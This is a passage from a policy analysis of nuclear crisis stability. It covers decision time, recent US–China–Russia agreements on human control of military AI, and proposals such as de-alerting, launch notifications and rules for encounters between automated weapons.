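Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. According to Trump, Putin told him by telephone that Russia would have to answer the attack, and within days Russia fired large numbers of conventional missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities. It also moved bombers to more remote bases. A year earlier, Ukrainian drones had damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons then either.

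The simplest explanation is that Russia's second-strike capability was secure. Its silo missiles, mobile launchers and submarines were untouched, so it had no reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate and could take days to choose a response. Its leaders may also have worried about how the United States or China would react if Russia used nuclear weapons. The attack is poor evidence of what Russia would do if a nuclear-armed rival hit its bombers and radars at the start of a war, because Russia might then expect missiles to follow.

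### Build-ups, alerts and preventive attacks

When a rival's new weapon has suddenly shifted the perceived balance of power, governments have mostly bought weapons, spread out their forces and raised their alert levels. Statements and alerts were the reactions most likely to frighten a rival during a crisis, because they took days or weeks, while new weapons took years. Arms races have been more common than preventive wars, as the worked example gives reason to expect.

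States have carried out preventive attacks, but only against rivals without nuclear weapons. The table lists some prominent cases in which governments considered or carried out an attack to stop a rival's nuclear progress.

| Years | Possible attacker and target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1954 | United States, Soviet Union | From 1949 | No attack |
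| 1963–1964 | United States, China | Not until October 1964 | No attack |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Yes, a few | Threats, then talks |
| 1981 | Israel, Iraq | No | Israel bombed a reactor |
| 2007 | Israel, Syria | No | Israel bombed a reactor |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States, Iran | No | Both bombed nuclear sites |

The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 is the closest case to a preventive attack on a nuclear power. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck Chinese nuclear sites. China's leaders left Beijing and put their forces on alert that October, although the two governments had already agreed to talk. China had only a small arsenal, but Soviet leaders may have hesitated because they could not be sure of destroying all of it, feared a long conventional war, or knew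 that the Americans disapproved. They may also have been bluffing.

The absence of such wars between nuclear powers is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If there had been ten episodes in which one nuclear power had reason to think that another was about to gain a major advantage, and each had carried a 10 per cent risk of attack, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of seeing no attacks. Historians could argue over the number of episodes, but too few have occurred to rule out a risk of that size.

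No nuclear power in the known episodes had good reason to expect that a rival would soon be able to destroy its entire arsenal, which is the prospect that most worries writers on advanced AI. American planners in the late 1950s feared for their bombers, but they would soon have missile submarines. Soviet leaders in 1983 feared for their command posts, but they had thousands of warheads in silos and at sea. China may have been more vulnerable in 1969 than either, and it was the only one of the three to evacuate its leaders.

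## Agreements and proposals to lengthen decision time and avoid surprise

The governments with the largest nuclear arsenals have begun to discuss some of these dangers. Since 2024, they have mostly agreed on who should make decisions or promised more talks, and have done little to give leaders more time to decide.

### What governments have agreed since 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time American and Chinese leaders had said so together, although the United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022. Biden and Xi did not define control or set up a way to verify it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to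 disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to forgoing one.

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington, Presidents Xi and Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Weeks later it was still unclear what would count as an incident or who would answer a call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need a shared threshold for telling each other.

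The channel could help if a company's software agent broke into another country's power grid and the victim could not tell whether a government had ordered it. But it can calm a frightened government only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of the three countries' leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a short joint statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no timetable. The day before the summit, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), from the American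 nuclear security non-profit NTI, argued that clear orders to start expert talks would be a significant result. A week after the summit, the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, according to the Russian news agency Bashinform.

Xi may have softened his position slightly. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that his published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. But Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, so China has probably not dropped the condition.

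The joint declaration does not mention AI. The claim that Trump and Xi also reached an understanding on military AI comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described their separate meeting on television the next day. He gives two versions of it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one, humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second version might not cover a drone that returns fire, as the first would, and a flash war could start with such a small clash. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed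 that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and no successor had replaced it by the time of the summit. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed inspectors to check compliance. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

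New START never limited flight times or alert levels, so its end did not directly shorten anyone's decision time. The indirect danger is that planners who cannot check a rival's forces have to guess, and a wrong guess can be expensive, as the missile gap showed. The European Council on Foreign Relations paper *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still carry out several risk-reduction measures from the Cold War. China has far fewer such agreements with Russia and barely any with the United States.

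### Why human control does not preserve time

A government can keep a promise of human control and still leave the person in control only a few seconds. If Sanaullah's account is right, Pakistani officers had 30 to 45 seconds to judge the missile approaching Nur Khan. The man who shot down Flight PS752 also controlled his weapon, but he could not reach anyone who knew what he was shooting at.

The person may also see only what a machine has selected. Suppose software tracks 1,000 objects and shows a commander the three it rates most dangerous, each with a recommended response. The commander can refuse all three recommendations, but has little chance of noticing if the software has misidentified an airliner as a bomber, because the screen shows neither the raw signal nor the other 997 objects, which might have made the mistake obvious. Automation bias makes a refusal even less likely.

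Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions must stay with people. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States develop policy and technical criteria for how and when to keep humans in the loop on all nuclear-related processes. Useful criteria would have to give those people a minimum time to decide and access to data that the software had not filtered.

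An agreement would also have to specify what a weapon does if nobody responds in time. A weapon that fires unless someone stops it would attack, while one that needs approval would hold fire and could lose the chance to hit its target. Navies will not accept an approval requirement for guns that defend a ship against missiles, because failing to stop a missile could kill the crew. The case for requiring approval is much stronger for attacks that can wait, and for any step towards using nuclear weapons.

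### Giving leaders more time

The most direct way to give a president more time is to stop planning to launch on warning. If the president ordered the armed forces to plan on retaliating only after warheads had landed, the seven minutes in Blair's timetable would matter less, and a false alarm would end when nothing exploded.

Opponents reply that this would sacrifice the silo missiles and make an attack more tempting. The United States has about 400 silo missiles. If it also had eight submarines at sea, each carrying 20 missiles with four warheads apiece, losing every silo would still leave it 640 warheads, enough to destroy any country.

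In the false-alarm example, an alarm from one sensor meant a 9 per cent chance of a real attack. Launching early would then make sense only if saving the silo missiles in a real attack were worth more than ten times the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If a second, independent sensor agreed, the chance rose to 99 per cent, and saving the missiles would have to be worth only about a hundredth of that harm. But if an accidental war killed 100 million people, a hundredth of the harm would be a million deaths, and firing the silo missiles would not stop any incoming warheads.

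This argument is strong for a country with submarines at sea and a command system that can reach them. It is weaker for one that could lose its whole force, or whose leaders would probably die before giving an order. A rival also cannot verify the change, since a missile looks the same whether or not the government would wait for an explosion before launching it. Verification matters less here than in most agreements, because a government that stops relying on launch on warning is less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not its rival believes it has stopped.

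#### Lowering alert levels

A rival can more easily see physical changes to weapons. If technicians take warheads off missiles or remove parts that a launch requires, nobody can fire the missiles within minutes, even if a warning screen shows an attack. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 silo missiles off alert. Eight days later, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, including taking about 500 missiles off alert. The two leaders acted without a treaty, which shows that large reductions in readiness can happen quickly. But the Cold War was ending, and neither leader expected an attack.

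In 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but this had much less effect. Neither side could verify that the other had kept the promise, and crews could have re-aimed the missiles in minutes or less.

If two states lower the alert levels of their missiles, both might race to restore them in a crisis. Suppose that each state has 400 silo missiles without warheads and can make 20 ready per day. If one starts five days before the other notices, it will have 100 missiles ready. With three warheads on each missile, it could aim two warheads at each of 150 enemy silos. Each state would therefore have reason to start first, which is the same instability that lower alert levels were meant to remove.

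Supporters of lower alert levels answer that racing to put missiles back on alert would be pointless if both sides kept submarines on patrol, because destroying the other side's silos would not prevent retaliation. Inspectors could also reduce the head start of the side that moved first by reporting any work on the missiles. Lower alert levels are therefore safest for countries with secure submarine forces, and could be dangerous for a country that keeps all its warheads in one store.

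#### Launch notifications

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch area and the expected area of impact. An officer who sees a missile launched at the announced place and time then has an innocent explanation for it. Such a notice could have shortened the alarm over the four Soviet missiles in March 1980.

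Russia and China have a similar agreement, but China and the United States do not. ECFR considers a three-way agreement one of the more feasible next steps. China has rejected calls to make new commitments, but it voluntarily notified the United States and other countries before its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

An attacker could announce a test to disguise an attack, but this would be unlikely to fool officers for long, because they could recognise a missile heading outside the announced impact area, and a test rarely involves hundreds of missiles. A more serious weakness is that the notice may not reach the radar crews. Norway gave notice of a rocket launch in 1995, but the Russian crews never received it.

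To solve that problem, ECFR suggests that China set up a counterpart to the nuclear risk reduction centres that the United States and Russia run around the clock. On 11 September 2001, American officials used theirs to reassure Russian leaders that the higher US alert level was not aimed at them. This is good evidence that a centre can help prevent one side's precautions from frightening the other, at least when the two governments are on reasonable terms.

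Advance notice cannot help with accidents, such as India's unplanned launch of a BrahMos cruise missile in March 2022. Under an agreement in place since 2005, India and Pakistan announce ballistic missile tests at least three days ahead, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles. A duty to report accidents immediately would fit the 2022 launch better. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a duty in 1971 for unexplained incidents that might lead to a nuclear explosion. In 2022, however, even a prompt call might have come too late.

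#### Independent sensors

A government can ensure that it has an independent second sensor by requiring one in its own procedures, building satellites and radars that work independently, or receiving data from another country. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for NTI, list improved confidence in warning as one of the opportunities commercial technology offers for nuclear security.

Russia and the United States briefly shared warning data at the end of 1999, when both feared that computers would fail at the change to the year 2000. Officers from the two countries monitored the data together in Colorado. In June 2000, Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. The Colorado experiment showed that officers from rival countries could work side by side, but it did not test how they would act during a real alarm in a crisis.

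Data from the suspected attacker would have limited value in such an alarm, because a government that had just attacked might report no launches, as an innocent one would. Data from a third country's sensors would be more convincing if they did not depend on the same equipment. Sharing data also lets a rival learn where a warning system is weak, though governments could limit this by reporting only the launches they detect and keeping the raw signals secret.

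Radar may confirm a glider attack too late to be useful. A rule requiring a second sensor therefore works best in a country that doesn't plan to launch on warning, because its officers can wait for confirmation.

#### Forces and command systems that can survive

Survivable forces make the other measures less risky. Russia's restraint after it lost some of its bombers in June 2025 fits this view, though Russia had other reasons for restraint too. Besides the cost, the main drawback is that a rival may mistake the new forces for preparations to attack. The best answer is Ellsberg's condition that such weapons should not greatly help their owner to strike first. A state can also spend money on protecting its leaders and communications instead of buying more warheads.

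Governments can also look for faults in their own safeguards without waiting for an agreement. In November 2026 a group that included former senior American officials met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use, according to NTI (2026). The talks were unofficial and non-binding, but a country that corrects a fault in its own warning system benefits even if its rival does nothing, so neither side has much reason to cheat.

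### Rules for encounters between automated weapons

In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Such collisions led the two navies to negotiate the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and refrain from mock attacks such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

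In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous weapons. States might agree that uncrewed vehicles would keep a minimum distance from each other, show where they came from, and announce areas where they might fire without human approval. States could also require a vehicle under attack to withdraw until a person gave it new orders. That would give two automated forces something like the circuit breakers that stopped the 2010 stock market crash.

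A minimum distance gives people time, but the amount depends on speed. The table shows how long two vehicles heading straight for each other would take to close a 10 km gap.

| Vehicles | Speed of each | Time to close 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed boats | 56 km/h (30 knots) | Just over 5 minutes |
| Propeller drones | 200 km/h | 90 seconds |
| Jet drones | 900 km/h | 20 seconds |

Jet drones would have to stay 150 km apart to give an officer five minutes to decide, which is hardly practical in a narrow strait. The naval model therefore suits boats better than aircraft. It also does not address missiles fired across the gap. Distance can prevent the kind of error that Altmann and Sauer described, in which software mistakes a sudden movement for an attack.

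The American and Soviet navies reported fewer dangerous incidents after the 1972 agreement, but its effect is hard to measure. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, their warships shadowed each other in the Mediterranean for weeks without exchanging fire. However, they had also avoided exchanging fire before 1972, and relations had improved for other reasons. The agreement also could not stop deliberate acts, such as in February 1988, when two Soviet ships bumped two American warships on purpose in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

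The 1972 agreement set rules for behaviour that the other side could see and complain about, so neither side had to know what the other's captains were thinking. States could judge an uncrewed boat in the same way, even though they cannot inspect a rival's code and the rival could change it overnight. Such rules would not catch a hidden instruction to fire first in a war, so they would help more with misunderstandings in peacetime and early in a crisis than with a planned attack.

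Commanders would also worry that a rival could drive their drones away at will once it knew that the drones always withdrew. This is a real problem, but a smaller one than it would be for crewed ships, because a state that holds fire may lose a drone but not a crew. Trump's decision in June 2019 to call off strikes on Iran after it shot down a US drone suggests that leaders find the loss of a drone easier to accept.

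Some governments may prefer to wait until they know what the technology can do. Perry World House argues that people overstate this obstacle because armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that will still be developing for years. This argument is persuasive for doctrine and training, but less so for the software on a drone already in service. This is another reason to write rules about distance and behaviour rather than technology.

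### Avoiding a sudden shift in power

#### Advance notice of deployments

If a state told its rivals what it planned to deploy, where, how many and with what kind of warhead, they would be less likely to mistake a limited deployment for the start of a larger one. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union applied this idea to exercises when they agreed to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. Such notice takes little effort and might have reduced the alarm over an exercise like Able Archer.

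The evidence that advance notice reassures rivals is weaker for new weapons. NATO announced the Pershing II missiles four years before they arrived and offered to negotiate at the same time, but Soviet leaders were still frightened. In the theory of preventive war, long notice can even be harmful, as showing a prototype can, because it gives a rival time to attack before the weapon is deployed.

The notice would therefore have to come with a measure that made the shift in power smaller or slower, such as a limit on numbers or gradual deployment. States would also keep some weapons secret, so a rival could never treat the list as complete. But even an incomplete list could prevent misunderstandings about the weapons on it.

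#### Limits on weapons that threaten second strikes

The elimination of the Pershing II is also the best evidence that an agreement can restore warning time. The missile needed about ten minutes to reach its targets. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, including every Pershing II, while inspectors from each side watched. Submarines could still fire from close to the coast. Inspection worked well for the weapons that both sides had declared, but the treaty failed over a new Russian cruise missile. The United States said the missile broke the treaty, Russia said it was within the rules, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

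A ban on testing missiles on depressed trajectories, as Gronlund and Wright suggested, would be easier to check. Satellites and radars can track test flights, and few commanders would rely on a missile for a surprise attack if it had never been tested on such a trajectory. A state could still prepare with computer simulations, but it would have less confidence in the results.

ECFR suggests that the countries with the three largest arsenals each voluntarily limit themselves to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the number in New START. It cites Jeffrey Lewis's judgement that China would probably stay below this even if it loaded every launcher. Beijing might therefore accept the limit, but it would do little to ease China's fear of a first strike. Aiming two warheads at each of China's 320 new silos would take 640 warheads, and the United States already has about 1,800 deployed. ECFR concedes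 that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

China's basic objection is that its arsenal is much smaller. *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. Equal limits on launchers avoid part of this dispute because they do not require China to accept a lower limit than its rivals. ECFR thinks Britain and France might help persuade China by joining the easier measures, although both have long resisted wider talks for the same reason as China.

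#### Credible signals of restraint

China proposes that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council promise each other never to use nuclear weapons first. If they all believed the promise, none would need to fear a first strike from the others, and short warning would matter much less. But the promise is easy to make, and a government could break it overnight. ECFR notes that critics consider it unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. American allies, for instance, might feel less protected against a conventional attack and want their own nuclear weapons.

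A government can make a promise not to launch a surprise attack more convincing by giving up something it would need to break it. Storing warheads away from missiles makes a surprise attack slower and easier to detect, and destroyed missiles take years to replace. These steps also address the worry that a later leader may have different intentions, because that leader would face the same delay. However, a state that makes itself slower to attack may also become slower to retaliate, unless part of its force stays hidden and ready.

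Restraint in using AI is harder to verify than limits on missiles. An inspector can count missiles or watch one being cut up, but a state that promises not to use AI to find submarines can copy and hide the software. Rivals would have more success limiting the equipment that the software needs. For example, they could agree to keep underwater drones and sensors out of certain patrol areas, since a navy has some chance of finding a sensor on the seabed. This method would fail against a state that tracked mobile launchers from orbit, because the satellites also do ordinary work such as mapping and weather forecasting, and observers on the ground cannot see which program is used to analyze the images.
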